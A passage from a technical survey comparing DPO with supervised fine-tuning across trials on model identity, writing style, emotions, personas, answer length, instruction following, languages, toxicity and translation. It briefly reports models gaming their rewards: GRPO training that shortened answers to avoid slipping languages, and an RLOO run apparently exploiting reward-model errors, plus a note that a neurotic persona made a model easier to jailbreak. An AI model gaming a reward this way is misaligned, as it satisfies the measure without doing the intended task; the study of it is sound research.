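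That starting model had more capability for DPO to bring out. Olmo 3's SFT stage for reasoning used about 2.3 million examples, seven times as many as Tülu 2's, and the later part of its pretraining had already included reasoning traces. Training Tülu 2's SFT checkpoint on the Olmo 3 pairs, and testing it with and without worked examples, would help separate these causes.

At least two open recipes from 2026 still include a DPO stage. Instella-MoE applies DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning, and Ministral 3 uses online DPO. Two recipes are too few to show a trend, and Instella-MoE's preference data came directly from Olmo 3.

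## Trials on style, identity and instruction following

In a coding exercise from the lesson *DPO in Practice*, Zhu uses DPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, to call itself Deep Qwen instead of Qwen. This is closer to a test of DPO on one small edit than the DPO stage of a released model, which changes many things at once.

### Renaming a small model

The exercise uses a public dataset of 1,000 conversations in which a user asks an assistant about its identity. Zhu uses the model's own answer to each prompt as the rejected answer. A script changes "Qwen" to "Deep Qwen" in that answer to make the chosen one. Zhu also replaces Qwen's default system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) because it states the model's name and developer.

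After training, the model called itself Deep Qwen in its answers to three questions, including "Are you ChatGPT?" Zhu says everything else stayed the same, including the model's knowledge and the company it named as its developer. Three questions about identity are weak evidence for that, since they can't show whether training damaged anything else.

The result also depends on the training settings. In the course forum thread *DPO performed on the provided code-lab leads to gibberish result*, Saurav described training the same Qwen model on all 1,000 pairs and getting gibberish. Another member got the exercise to work, credited better training settings, and then did the task with SFT alone. These are informal runs in which GPT-5.5 did most of the work, and nobody compared their side effects, but they suggest that this renaming doesn't need rejected answers.

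Olmo 3 also learned its name during SFT, from a small set of identity prompts its developers put in the data. Their task was easier than Zhu's in one respect, because a base model has no settled name to replace.

### What a rejected answer adds when the old name must go

SFT also lowers the old name's score, but only in proportion to that name's current probability. If training brings "Llama" down from 50% to 1%, SFT's downward push on it falls to a fiftieth of its initial strength. Under DPO with beta at 0.1, the push after the same drop is still about half its initial strength if "Athene" has meanwhile risen from 0.1% to 90%.

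DPO therefore keeps suppressing the old name after it has become rare in answers to the training prompts. That could help with prompts unlike those in the training set, such as ones that are in another language or open with "Hi Llama", where the old name may still be common. It could also do harm, because the model still needs the word "Llama" to answer questions about Llama.

Zhu's exercise can't settle this, because the new name contains the old one. The model only has to insert "Deep" before "Qwen", and the chosen answers make "Qwen" more likely after "Deep". Replacing "Llama" with "Athene" would be a better test of unlearning.

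The exercise has the shortcut problem that Zhu warns about. Every chosen answer contains "Deep" in a position where the rejected answer does not, so making "Deep" more likely lowers the loss whether or not the model has learned that the word belongs only in its own name. An overtrained model might correctly call itself Deep Qwen but also add "Deep" to other names, such as writing "Deep Python" when explaining how to install Python.

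With SFT, a developer can guard against this by adding ordinary questions and the model's usual answers to the training data. That doesn't work with DPO, because if the chosen and rejected answers to a question are identical, their log-ratios cancel and the pair has no effect on the weights. The developer would instead need either rejected answers that misuse the new name or an SFT term on ordinary answers.

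For identity, the case that DPO has an advantage over fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone is mostly inferred from the loss function. The forum runs are the closest thing to a comparison, and both methods worked in them.

### One person's writing style

DPO has a better record in imitating a particular person's writing style. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, developed DITTO, a method that needs fewer than ten examples of the person's emails, articles or blog posts. It begins with a short round of SFT on the examples. The model then writes its own texts for the same prompts, and DPO trains it to prefer the person's texts to its own. The model periodically writes new texts for this comparison as training continues.

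In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare the person's text with the model's current writing, and 20% compare it with the model's writing from earlier in training. The last 10% compare newer model samples with older ones, on the assumption that the model has been improving.

On Mistral 7B, DITTO's win rate was on average 11 points higher than that of SFT on the same examples, 33 points higher than that of prompting Mistral with the examples, and 18 points higher than that of prompting GPT-4 in the same way. In a study with 16 people, who made their examples by editing emails written by GPT-4, DITTO's lead over SFT was 12 points.

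This is the clearest case among these trials of DPO beating SFT on the same good answers. It doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, though, because DITTO includes SFT and then trains for longer on extra text that the model writes. Shaikh and colleagues give the larger amount of data as one reason for the result.

The rejected texts contain no new information about the author. Swamy and colleagues proved an equivalence that implies rejecting the model's own fresh samples should at first push the model in the same direction as SFT. DITTO probably does better because it can train for longer without memorising the few examples. SFT makes their exact wording more likely on every pass, whereas DPO's updates shrink once the margin between chosen and rejected texts is large.

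Shaikh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, their method can outperform the person who supplied the examples. That would be welcome in mathematics, but in email it would mean exaggerating the writer's style into parody. Drawing fresh rejected samples from the current model limits this risk, because once the model's emails match the writer's on average, the new pairs stop pushing its style any further.

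### Emotions and personality traits

DPO did much worse in a comparison of ways to make a model express an emotion. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) tested prompting, SFT, DPO and vector injection, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the network's internal activations as it writes. They used tests adapted from psychology, such as asking the model to recall a memory or complete an ambiguous story, and GPT-4o labelled the emotion in each open-ended answer. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

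| Method | Open-ended answers with the target emotion | Target emotion picked from a list | Fluency, out of 5 | Coherence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Prompt with instructions only | 77.5% | 100% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| SFT | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

Prompting easily outperformed training, and the untrained model could already express the emotions when asked. By the definitions used here, training therefore changed the model's behaviour.

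The SFT and DPO runs used different training data, so the gap between them is weaker evidence about the two losses than it appears. The SFT run in the table used everyday sentences rewritten in an emotional tone, while the DPO run used texts by ordinary people, sorted by emotion. Two such texts probably differ in subject, length and author as well as emotion, and DPO would learn all of those differences. A neutral sentence and its emotional rewrite come much closer to differing only in emotion, which is the kind of pair that should suit DPO.

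DPO was also hard to control. More SFT steps strengthened the emotion fairly smoothly and left the text fluent, while more DPO steps affected the emotion unpredictably and consistently made the writing worse. Banayeeanzade and colleagues saw the same general pattern in three other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

For personality, the training data consisted of statements that express a trait or its opposite. On extraversion, models trained with either SFT or DPO did well on a multiple-choice questionnaire but poorly when they had to describe how they would act in a situation, or when a classifier judged their personality from their writing. The models had apparently learned which statements to agree with, but little of that carried over to how they wrote, so testing with the questionnaire alone would have overestimated both methods.

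Changing a model's personality can have side effects. Training a model with SFT to be more neurotic made it easier to jailbreak. Prompting has drawbacks too. A prompt with examples of extraversion pushed nearly every answer on one test to the top of the scale, leaving little variety.

### Personas under pressure

Instructions in a prompt are easy to override, which gives training an advantage. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models 11 personas, including humorous, poetic, loving and deliberately malicious ones. They described each persona in about ten first-person statements. Those for the humorous persona included a willingness to tease the user gently.

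A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, was given the statements and answered prompts, and its answers became the chosen ones. The model in training answered the same prompts without the statements, and its answers became the rejected ones. The DPO loss used a beta of 0.1 and included an SFT term with a weight of 0.1. After DPO, the model was trained with SFT on 12,000 texts it had just written in character. In 10,000 of them it reflected on its own personality, and the other 2,000 were ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself.

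To test the personas, Maiya and colleagues added instructions to 500 prompts telling the model to drop any role-play and answer as its real self. A classifier trained to recognise the 11 personas scored the responses. Models given a persona only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. The trained models kept their personas best on average.

In a second test, the untrained model wrote the first answer, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The scores below are F1 scores, which combine two kinds of classification error. A perfect score is 1.

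| Model | After DPO | After DPO and SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

After DPO alone, a model was more likely to slip back into the voice of the previous answer. Adding a second stage of SFT made the persona last, which fits poorly with the rule of using DPO for small changes of behaviour. But the second stage also added new data, including long conversations that may have prepared the models for a multi-turn test, so the SFT loss may not be what made the persona last. A language model judge also rated the fully trained models more coherent than the DPO-only ones in 75% to 88% of comparisons.

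Maiya and colleagues did not test SFT on GLM's answers alone, so we don't know whether the rejected answers helped. They may have introduced a distraction, because the two answers in each pair differ in both persona and the model that wrote them. DPO could have taught the students some of GLM's general style along with the character.

The side effects were mostly small, but larger than Maiya and colleagues suggest when they say that only the malicious persona changed benchmark scores notably. Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with a persona devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4 with the loving one, with a standard error of about 1.2 points on each score. Its score on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, rose from 59.5 to about 70 with both personas. Training a model to be loving is unlikely to improve its grammar, so the training may have changed how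 the model handles that test's format.

These results are consistent with DPO's poor results on emotions. Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured how strongly a model expressed a trait when nothing opposed it, a setting in which prompting is hard to outperform. Maiya and colleagues measured whether the trait survived an attempt to remove it. Maiya and colleagues' preference pairs were also better matched, because both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt. Neither experiment shows that DPO outperforms supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone.

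### Longer answers

DPO often makes answers longer when nobody wants it to. After DPO, the average answer from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model grew by 40%, from 1,011 to 1,414 characters, and the model's AlpacaEval score rose by 8.5 points. Judges tend to favour longer answers, so some of that rise could have come from length alone.

The second version of AlpacaEval offers a correction called the length-controlled win rate. It fits a formula to the judge's decisions that, in simplified form, is

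$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(q + \gamma\,\Delta)$$

where $q$ stands for how good the model's answers are, $\Delta$ for how much longer they are than the competitor's, and $\gamma$ for how much the judge cares about length. The corrected score is the prediction with $\Delta$ set to zero. If $q$ is 0.4 and extra length contributes another 0.6, the raw win rate is 73% and the corrected one 60%.

DPO's gains in chat remain after this correction. Olmo 3's AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled, and the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's score still rose from 21.8 to 43.3. But the formula corrects only for length, so it does not remove any preference for headings, lists or a confident tone. It may also lower the scores of answers that are longer because they contain more information.

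Changing the loss helps less than one might expect because it doesn't alter the preference pairs. Length-normalised DPO, used in Tülu 3, stops tiny changes in token probabilities from adding up over a long answer. But if the chosen answers are longer than the rejected ones because they include more explanation, the model still learns to write longer answers.

Ettinger and colleagues limited the length difference between the chosen and rejected answers in their pairs. Before the limit, the chosen answer was longer by at least 538 tokens, or roughly 400 words, in a fifth of their judged pairs, and by at least 564 tokens in a fifth of the strong-and-weak Qwen pairs. They tried several limits and settled on 100 tokens. This lowered mathematics scores, but people who compared the resulting models informally almost always preferred the shorter answers, even though the wordier model had a higher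 benchmark average.

DPO clearly outperformed chosen-only fine-tuning in an experiment by Tajwar and colleagues where the ideal answer was much shorter than the model's usual ones.

### Instructions that a program can check

A program can check whether an answer follows some instructions, such as using fewer than 100 words or mentioning a given phrase twice, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's taste. IFEval contains about 540 prompts with 25 types of such constraints. IFBench uses constraint types that IFEval lacks, which helps distinguish a general habit of following constraints from practice on familiar ones.

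IFEval's strict score checks the answer exactly as written, while its loose score allows small deviations such as an introductory line. The instruction-level score counts each constraint separately, and the prompt-level score counts only answers that meet every constraint. If a model meets each of three constraints 80% of the time, independently, it passes the whole prompt 51% of the time. At 90% it would pass 73% of the time, so a modest gain in reliability on each constraint can look like a big improvement at the prompt level.

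Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of checking to produce training data with AutoIF, the method introduced in *Self-play with Execution Feedback*. A language model expands a short handwritten list of constraints and writes several checking programs and test cases for each. AutoIF discards programs that don't run or that fail half of the tests. The model also translates each program back into an instruction, and AutoIF discards the program if this translation contradicts the original instruction.

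AutoIF then attaches the constraints to real user requests and generates several answers to each. It uses answers that pass more than half of the checks for SFT and as the chosen answers for DPO. Answers that fail every check become the rejected answers. AutoIF also drops requests that conflict with their constraint, such as a request for a news article in two words.

Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on data from Qwen2-72B and from GPT-4. The table gives loose prompt-level scores on IFEval and scores on FollowBench, which uses GPT-4 to judge how well a model follows more open-ended instructions.

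| Training | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 52.3 |
| SFT, data from Qwen2-72B | 44.5 | 53.3 |
| The same SFT, then offline DPO | 44.7 | 54.0 |
| The same SFT, then online DPO | 46.6 | 56.6 |
| SFT, data from GPT-4 | 52.9 | 55.1 |
| The same SFT, then offline DPO | 59.3 | 54.4 |
| The same SFT, then online DPO | 59.5 | 55.7 |

With training data from Qwen2-72B, offline DPO raised the number of IFEval prompts passed by one, and online DPO raised it by about eleven. Each score has a standard error of around 2 points, so those gains could be noise. With data from GPT-4, offline DPO raised the number by about 35, which is more convincing. But the FollowBench score fell by 0.7 points, so the model had improved on constraints like those in its training data without getting better at following other instructions.

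The source of the data mattered more than the DPO stage. Switching the data source from Qwen2-72B to GPT-4 raised the SFT score by 8.4 points, and adding DPO after that raised it by at most another 6.6. SFT on ordinary, unchecked ChatGPT conversations lowered the score from 43.6 to 33.5.

In these experiments, DPO was applied only after SFT. The model had already trained on 25,000 checked answers before DPO trained it on up to 15,000 new pairs, and no arm used the new chosen answers for more SFT. Pan and colleagues did make that comparison with general-purpose data. DPO's lead on IFEval ranged from about 3 points when the worst answers were used as the rejected ones to almost nothing when the model's own answers were used. DPO can therefore improve instruction following more than SFT on the chosen answers alone, but this depends on what the rejected answers get wrong. Olmo 3's reasoning models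 lost 2 to 3 points on IFEval during DPO with pairs designed around reasoning.

### Compliance or skill

A model may fail to follow a constraint because it lacks the ability, or it may have the ability but not use it reliably. Any assistant can end an answer with a required phrase, so doing so more reliably is a change in behaviour. Writing a paragraph without the letter "e" is harder, because a language model reads and writes tokens, most of which contain several letters. Writing an exact number of words requires some way of counting. Improvement on either of these harder tasks could be a gain in capability.

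The clearest cases of improved compliance come from two large models that Dong and colleagues trained on the models' own outputs. Online DPO raised the strict prompt-level score of Qwen2-72B-Instruct from 77.1 to 80.2 and that of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 77.8 to 80.2. Each model's chosen answers came from its own samples, so it could already meet those constraints at least some of the time, and training made it do so more often. FollowBench scores also rose, by 4.6 and 5.6 points, which suggests that the improvement carried over to instructions that no program had checked. The reported results do not include an SFT arm for these models.

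The 7-billion-parameter model is harder to classify, because GPT-4's answers could have taught it something it couldn't do before. Training on a sixty-fourth of the pairs, or about 230, was enough to get part of the benefit. The model reached nearly 55% on IFEval, 11 points above its starting score, though most of that rise probably came from the SFT beforehand. The other pairs added 4 more points. Two hundred examples can make a model follow instructions more reliably, but they seem too few to teach it a skill like counting words. Measuring pass@k for each type of constraint would show whether it learned new skills, and would take little work because the checking programs already exist.

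Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter Instruct model gained 6.6 points on IFBench during DPO, while its IFEval score stayed level. Practice on IFEval's types of constraint can't explain the IFBench gain. The DPO data also made the model much better at reasoning puzzles, and planning an answer around an unfamiliar constraint may draw on the same ability. This is perhaps the best candidate for a gain in skill, although this trial also lacks an SFT arm.

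In real products, a developer's rules in the system prompt may conflict with what the user asks for. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports results for several small models trained with SFT and then DPO. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct followed 83.8% of prompts on a version of IFEval that puts the constraints in the system prompt, but it passed only 66.9% of handwritten tests of keeping to a developer's rules. Evidently, a model that does well on word counts and required phrases can still break a rule when a user pushes against it.

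The starting model also made a large difference on rule-keeping tests with distracting material. The pretrained Llama 3 8B finished at 66.7% after SFT and DPO, while the version Meta had already instruction-tuned finished at 80.6%. The 95% intervals, 62.5 to 70.8 and 77.2 to 83.9, don't overlap. On the handwritten tests, the two versions finished within 3 points of each other.

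## Trials in many languages

Zhu's list of small changes that suit DPO also includes multilingual answers, which could mean three different improvements. A model can start answering in the language of the question, which is a change of behaviour if it could already write in that language. It can also write better answers in that language, or gain knowledge in that language and correctly answer questions it used to get wrong.

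### A fall after training on English pairs

DPO can make a model worse in languages other than English, as happened with Tülu 2. Ivison and colleagues tested it on TyDiQA, a set of questions in several languages. Each prompt included one worked example and a passage containing the answer, so the test measured reading more than knowledge. The score, F1, measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

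| Size | Untuned Llama 2 | After SFT | After DPO | Growth in answer length during DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 51.2 | 46.4 | 44.5 | 15% |
| 13B | 56.5 | 53.2 | 39.7 | 37% |
| 70B | 62.6 | 53.6 | 35.8 | 40% |

SFT had already lowered the multilingual scores, and DPO lowered them further, by 17.8 points in the largest model. Ivison and colleagues point out that the data for both stages was mostly English. They think DPO probably moved answers in other languages further from the training data, and they suggest adding multilingual data to both stages. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) does this for Hindi, using English and translated Hindi data in both SFT and DPO.

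The answer format could also explain much of the fall. If the reference answer has two words and the model puts them in a correct twelve-word sentence, F1 drops from 100 to 29. DPO made Tülu 2 wordier, and the model sizes whose answers lengthened most also lost the most on TyDiQA. However, the lengths come from AlpacaEval, which is in English, and three models are too few to establish a pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a much stronger model than the untuned 7B Llama 2 and probably has better reading comprehension, yet both scored 51.2 on TyDiQA.

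The TyDiQA result is good evidence that DPO on English pairs changes what a model writes in other languages, but weak evidence that the model understands those languages less. Checking whether each output contains the reference answer, and which language it is in, would show how much of the drop in score comes from worse understanding.

### Answers in the wrong language

Models sometimes switch languages mid-answer or answer entirely in the wrong language, which researchers call language confusion. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows an example in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct puts Ukrainian words into a Korean answer. DPO looks ideal for fixing this, because the model can already write Korean and a rejected answer can show exactly what to avoid.

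SFT did better than DPO in the most direct comparison. In *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on about 10,000 Korean prompts, each with a chosen answer in Korean and a rejected one in English. SFT used only the Korean answers. They also tried ORPO, which adds a comparison of the two answers to the SFT loss and needs no reference model.

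The models then answered 1,000 prompts three times at each of three temperatures. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often. Lee and colleagues counted a sentence as Korean if at least 90% of its tokens were Korean. The table gives the percentage of answers in which more than 90% of sentences counted as Korean.

| Model and temperature | Before | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
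| SmolLM2 1.7B, 0.7 | 92.6 | 99.8 | 92.3 | 99.9 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, 1.0 | 88.5 | 100.0 | 94.4 | 100.0 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, 1.2 | 71.2 | 99.7 | 90.5 | 99.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B, 0.7 | 71.2 | 99.7 | 92.7 | 99.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B, 1.0 | 46.0 | 99.8 | 89.4 | 99.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B, 1.2 | 0.5 | 96.8 | 52.1 | 96.8 |

DPO usually reduced text in the wrong language, but SFT on the chosen answers nearly eliminated it. Lee and colleagues had expected SFT to do poorly because it doesn't explicitly penalize the wrong language. ORPO does, and it lowered the probability of mixed-language text relative to Korean text more than SFT did. This made almost no difference to what the models wrote, because they already produced so little wrong-language text after SFT.

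They leave open why DPO fell short. Their DPO runs used a different optimiser and batch size from the ORPO runs, and only one value of beta, so better settings might narrow the gap. DPO's loss may be another reason. With beta at 0.1 and answers of 100 tokens, DPO reaches a margin of 3 if each Korean token becomes 16% more likely and each English token 14% less likely. Its loss is then only 0.05, although many non-Korean tokens may still be likely enough to be sampled at a high temperature. SFT keeps raising the probability of the Korean tokens until they are likely.

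The rejected answers also didn't match the mistake of a model that switches to English partway through a Korean answer. They were in English from the first word, so they showed the model what not to write after English text, but the switch happens after Korean text.

TLPO, the method that Choo and colleagues propose, trains at the exact point of the slip. The model writes an answer, and a program finds the first token in a wrong language. The method then takes the model's most likely tokens at that position, lets the model continue each one for three more tokens, and checks the language of the result. Tokens that stay in the right language get a reward $R$ of, say, 1, and the others get 0. Each token's push is

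$$A_i = \frac{\pi(t_i)\,(R(t_i) - \mu)}{Z}$$

where $\pi(t_i)$ is the token's current probability, $\mu$ is the average reward weighted by those probabilities, and $Z$ makes the sizes of the pushes add up to 1. Suppose a Ukrainian token has a probability of 50% and two Korean ones have 30% and 10%. The pushes are then −0.5, +0.375 and +0.125. The Korean tokens share the gain in the same 3-to-1 ratio as before, so the model's preferences among acceptable words change as little as possible.

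Choo and colleagues compared TLPO with SFT, DPO and ORPO on four models, with Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese as target languages. They report that TLPO kept answers in the right language more consistently than the other methods and preserved accuracy on general tests. They argue that DPO on whole answers risks suppressing good text around one wrong word. This is consistent with the DPO loss, in which only the text before the two answers first differ cancels completely.

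They also tried GRPO, with a reward of +1 for an answer entirely in the right language and −1 for one that slipped into another. They dropped GRPO from the comparison after the answers kept getting shorter. A shorter answer has fewer chances to slip, so the reward favoured brevity as well as the right language.

### Better answers in 23 languages

In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) studied the quality of answers rather than which language they were in. They started from Aya 23 8B, a model trained with SFT in 23 languages but without preference training, and translated about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages.

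Each pair contained an answer that Cohere's Command R+ model wrote directly in the target language and one that the Command model wrote in English and a program then translated. A reward model picked the better answer and rejected the translated one 91% of the time, so DPO mostly taught the model to prefer natural text to machine translation. The other method was RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model being trained writes two new answers to each prompt and the same reward model scores them.

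GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' answers with those of the original Aya on 200 prompts in each language. It could rate two answers as tied, so a model with a win rate below 50% can still be an improvement on the original. The win rates are averages over all 23 languages.

| Preference data | DPO: wins | Losses | RLOO: wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only, 50,000 prompts | 43.3 | 40.6 | 46.4 | 38.9 |
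| 5 languages, 50,000 in total | 43.8 | 39.1 | 54.4 | 35.8 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 in total | 47.0 | 37.1 | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| 23 languages, 230,000 in total | 50.2 | 39.0 | 53.4 | 37.0 |

Offline DPO needed training data in a language to improve much in it. With English-only data, its win rate against the original model was just 2.0 points higher than its loss rate on the other 22 languages. Even if all the comparisons were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.4 points, so the gain could be chance. With data in five languages, DPO's lead over the original model on the other 18 was 3.8 points, compared with 19.4 for RLOO.

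RLOO's lead over DPO in win rate shrank as the data grew, from 10.6 points with five languages to 3.2 points with the largest dataset. The largest RLOO run got much worse after half a pass over the data. Dang and colleagues suspect that the model had begun to exploit errors in the reward model. The table shows the best checkpoint from that run.

These results support fresh samples over fixed pairs, as in the mathematics experiments, but DPO and RLOO also differed in other ways. DPO's pairs came from other models and mostly contrasted natural text with translations, while RLOO could learn from any difference that affected the reward model's score. Online DPO on Aya's own answers would isolate the effect of fresh samples.

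DPO's win rate in English fell from 52.0% with English-only data to 44.5% when the same amount of data was spread across 23 languages. Dang and colleagues infer that DPO is prone to interference between languages. But the 23-language dataset had only about 2,200 English prompts, and the fall amounts to 15 of the 200 test prompts. With 10,000 prompts in every language, the English win rate rose to 57.5%.

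The study did not test SFT on the chosen answers alone. SFT on Command R+'s natural answers might also have moved Aya away from translated-sounding text. The results therefore show that preference training can improve answers in many languages, but not that it does so better than SFT.

### Less toxic text in languages absent from the training data

Training on English-only pairs improved results in other languages much more when the aim was to reduce toxicity. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, ran DPO on 24,576 English pairs. In each pair, the chosen answer was a harmless continuation of a prompt and the rejected answer was a toxic one. They then gave the models about 1,000 prompts designed to draw out toxic text, with versions in 17 languages. Each model wrote 25 short continuations per prompt, and an automatic classifier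 scored them.

Before DPO, mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, wrote at least one toxic continuation for 46.8% of prompts. After DPO, that rate fell to 3.9%. It fell from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 56.8% to 23.2% for Aya 23 8B. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller reductions in the larger models to the training method, which adjusted less than 2% of those models' parameters.

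The models could already write harmless continuations, so this is a change of behaviour. However, the new text was 13% to 37% less predictable to a separate language model, a sign of lower fluency, and several models became more repetitive. Multiple-choice scores barely changed in BLOOM 7.1B, the only model tested on them, moving by between −0.07 and +0.68 points in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese.

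That last result shows that English preference pairs don't necessarily damage other languages, at least on tests where a long answer can't lower the score. This fits the idea that much of Tülu 2's fall on TyDiQA came from the format of its answers, but the comparison is only suggestive because Tülu 2's pairs were far more varied.

Li and colleagues attribute the transfer to shared representations. A multilingual model processes a toxic English sentence and its Spanish translation partly with the same neurons, so training that suppresses those neurons in English also suppresses them in Spanish. If so, transfer should be strongest for the languages that the model represents most like English.

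To test this, they took 200 prompts in each language and used mGPT's internal vectors to find each prompt's English counterpart. Toxicity fell more in languages where this search worked better, with a correlation of 0.73. Spanish, German and other Romance and Germanic languages benefited most. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, benefited least. A developer who trains only in English will therefore get the least benefit in the languages where the model is already weakest.

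The explanation isn't specific to DPO. SFT on the harmless English continuations would change the same shared network and might also transfer to other languages. Li and colleagues mention an earlier study in which SFT transferred poorly, but it used older models built for translation, so it doesn't settle whether SFT would transfer here.

Shared representations should also carry unwanted habits across languages. If English pairs reward longer answers, a model may write longer answers in Finnish too.

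### Translation

In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) compared SFT, DPO and a modified DPO loss on the same translation data. They started from ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT on human translations, and aimed to improve its translations between English and German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian.

One argument against more SFT is that a model trained to imitate reference translations can't be expected to surpass them. Human references are also sometimes flawed. One reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", without explaining the abbreviation, while GPT-4 gave the electoral council's full name. For translation into English, one automatic evaluator scored ALMA's output above the human reference 73% of the time, and another 60%. For translation from English, the figures were 42% and 35%.

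Xu and colleagues therefore collected three translations of each sentence: the human reference, GPT-4's and ALMA's own. The two evaluators scored all three without using any of them as the standard. The best became the chosen translation and the worst the rejected one, which gave about 20,000 pairs, with another 1,000 labelled by people. Their new loss, CPO, drops the reference model and adds an SFT term:

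$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \beta\log\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big) - \log\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

The table gives the two evaluators' average scores on separate test sentences. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a difference of 1.24 points on either scale matches human judgement about 80% of the time.

| System | From English: KIWI-XXL | XCOMET | Into English: KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
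|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 83.47 | 92.85 | 80.10 | 85.77 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 93.23 | 82.60 | 89.41 |
| ALMA before training | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| SFT on the chosen translations | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

Plain DPO performed worse than SFT in translation both from and into English, and it left the model slightly worse than before. CPO outperformed both methods, with its largest lead in translation from English. SFT alone achieved more than half of CPO's gain in translation into English.

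Imperfect references can't explain SFT's small effect here, because this run trained on the best of the three translations. The rejected translations must have contributed something, since CPO without its comparison term is SFT on the chosen translations. Removing the SFT term also lowered the scores, and adding one to ordinary DPO raised them significantly. Pang and colleagues saw the same pattern in mathematics.

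As written, the formula raises the chosen translation's log-probability mainly through the SFT term, which has a weight of 1. The comparison term adds at most beta, which is 0.1. CPO is thus closer to SFT than its name suggests, with a weak push away from bad translations.

The rejected translations worked best when they were nearly right. When Xu and colleagues replaced them with copies of the chosen translations in which words had been randomly deleted and neighbouring words swapped, the KIWI-XXL score for translation from English fell from 85.74 to 83.13. ALMA was unlikely to make such errors anyway, so it learned little from avoiding them. A wide quality gap between chosen and rejected answers is therefore not enough if the rejected ones contain mistakes that the model doesn't make.

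The same evaluators chose the training pairs and scored the results, so translations could score higher without being better. Choosing the pairs with one evaluator and testing with the other gave similar gains, though the two come from the same family. BLEU, an older score that counts phrases shared with a reference translation, fell from 31.9 to 27.0 for translation from English, but this fall is hard to interpret because the references themselves are in doubt.

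Human ratings partly support the gains measured by automatic metrics. Four bilingual speakers rated 400 translations from Chinese into English on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average rose from 4.86 before CPO to 5.16 after it. They preferred the new translation in 37.5% of cases and the old one in 22.2%, with ties in the rest. However, the largest automatic gains were in translation from English, for which there were no human ratings.

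### Knowledge and languages with little text

A model may answer a factual question correctly in English but not in Swahili. If it succeeds in Swahili when prompted to answer in English first and then translate, training that removes the need for the prompt has changed its behaviour. If it fails in both languages, training must supply the fact, and DPO can do so only if the chosen answer in the preference pair contains it.

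Knowledge scores hardly change. Dang and colleagues found that the best-performing kind of DPO training raised Aya's score on a multilingual version of MMLU from 48.2 to 48.5 and lowered its score on multilingual grade-school mathematics from 36.6 to 36.1. Training with RLOO instead lowered the two scores to 48.0 and 35.1.

*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports the same contrast for a 1.5-billion-parameter model focused on Russian. Between the SFT and DPO versions, the score on IFEval, which tests instruction-following in English, rose from 40.7 to 56.2. The score on Russian MMLU, which tests knowledge, stayed at 41.2, and the score on a Russian reading test fell from 64.0 to 63.1.

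When a model barely knows a language, its own mistakes may be less useful as rejected answers in DPO than another model's. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a language-tutoring project for low-resource languages (those with little training text), ran DPO on a Llama 3 model after SFT. The model scored better when Gemma 2 2B wrote the rejected answers than when it wrote them itself. The paper's explanation is that a model can't criticise itself usefully in a language it doesn't know, while another model's answers show a wider range of errors.

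Swamy and colleagues' equivalence suggests a different explanation. Using the model's own answers as the rejected ones would at first add little to the SFT it had just received, whereas using a separate writer's answers adds a new comparison. Whichever explanation is right, the result shows that the usual advice to build pairs from the model's own answers doesn't always hold.

Preference data from other languages can partly make up for a shortage in the target language. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) theoretically compares DPO that first learns from preference pairs in several languages with DPO that starts from a target-language SFT model and trains only on target-language pairs. In its bound, the benefit depends on how far the SFT model's preference loss in the target language is from the lowest achievable. Pairs from other languages should therefore help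 most where the SFT model has the most left to learn about which answers are better. The model still needs text in the target language to learn its vocabulary and grammar.

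## Trials on safety behaviour

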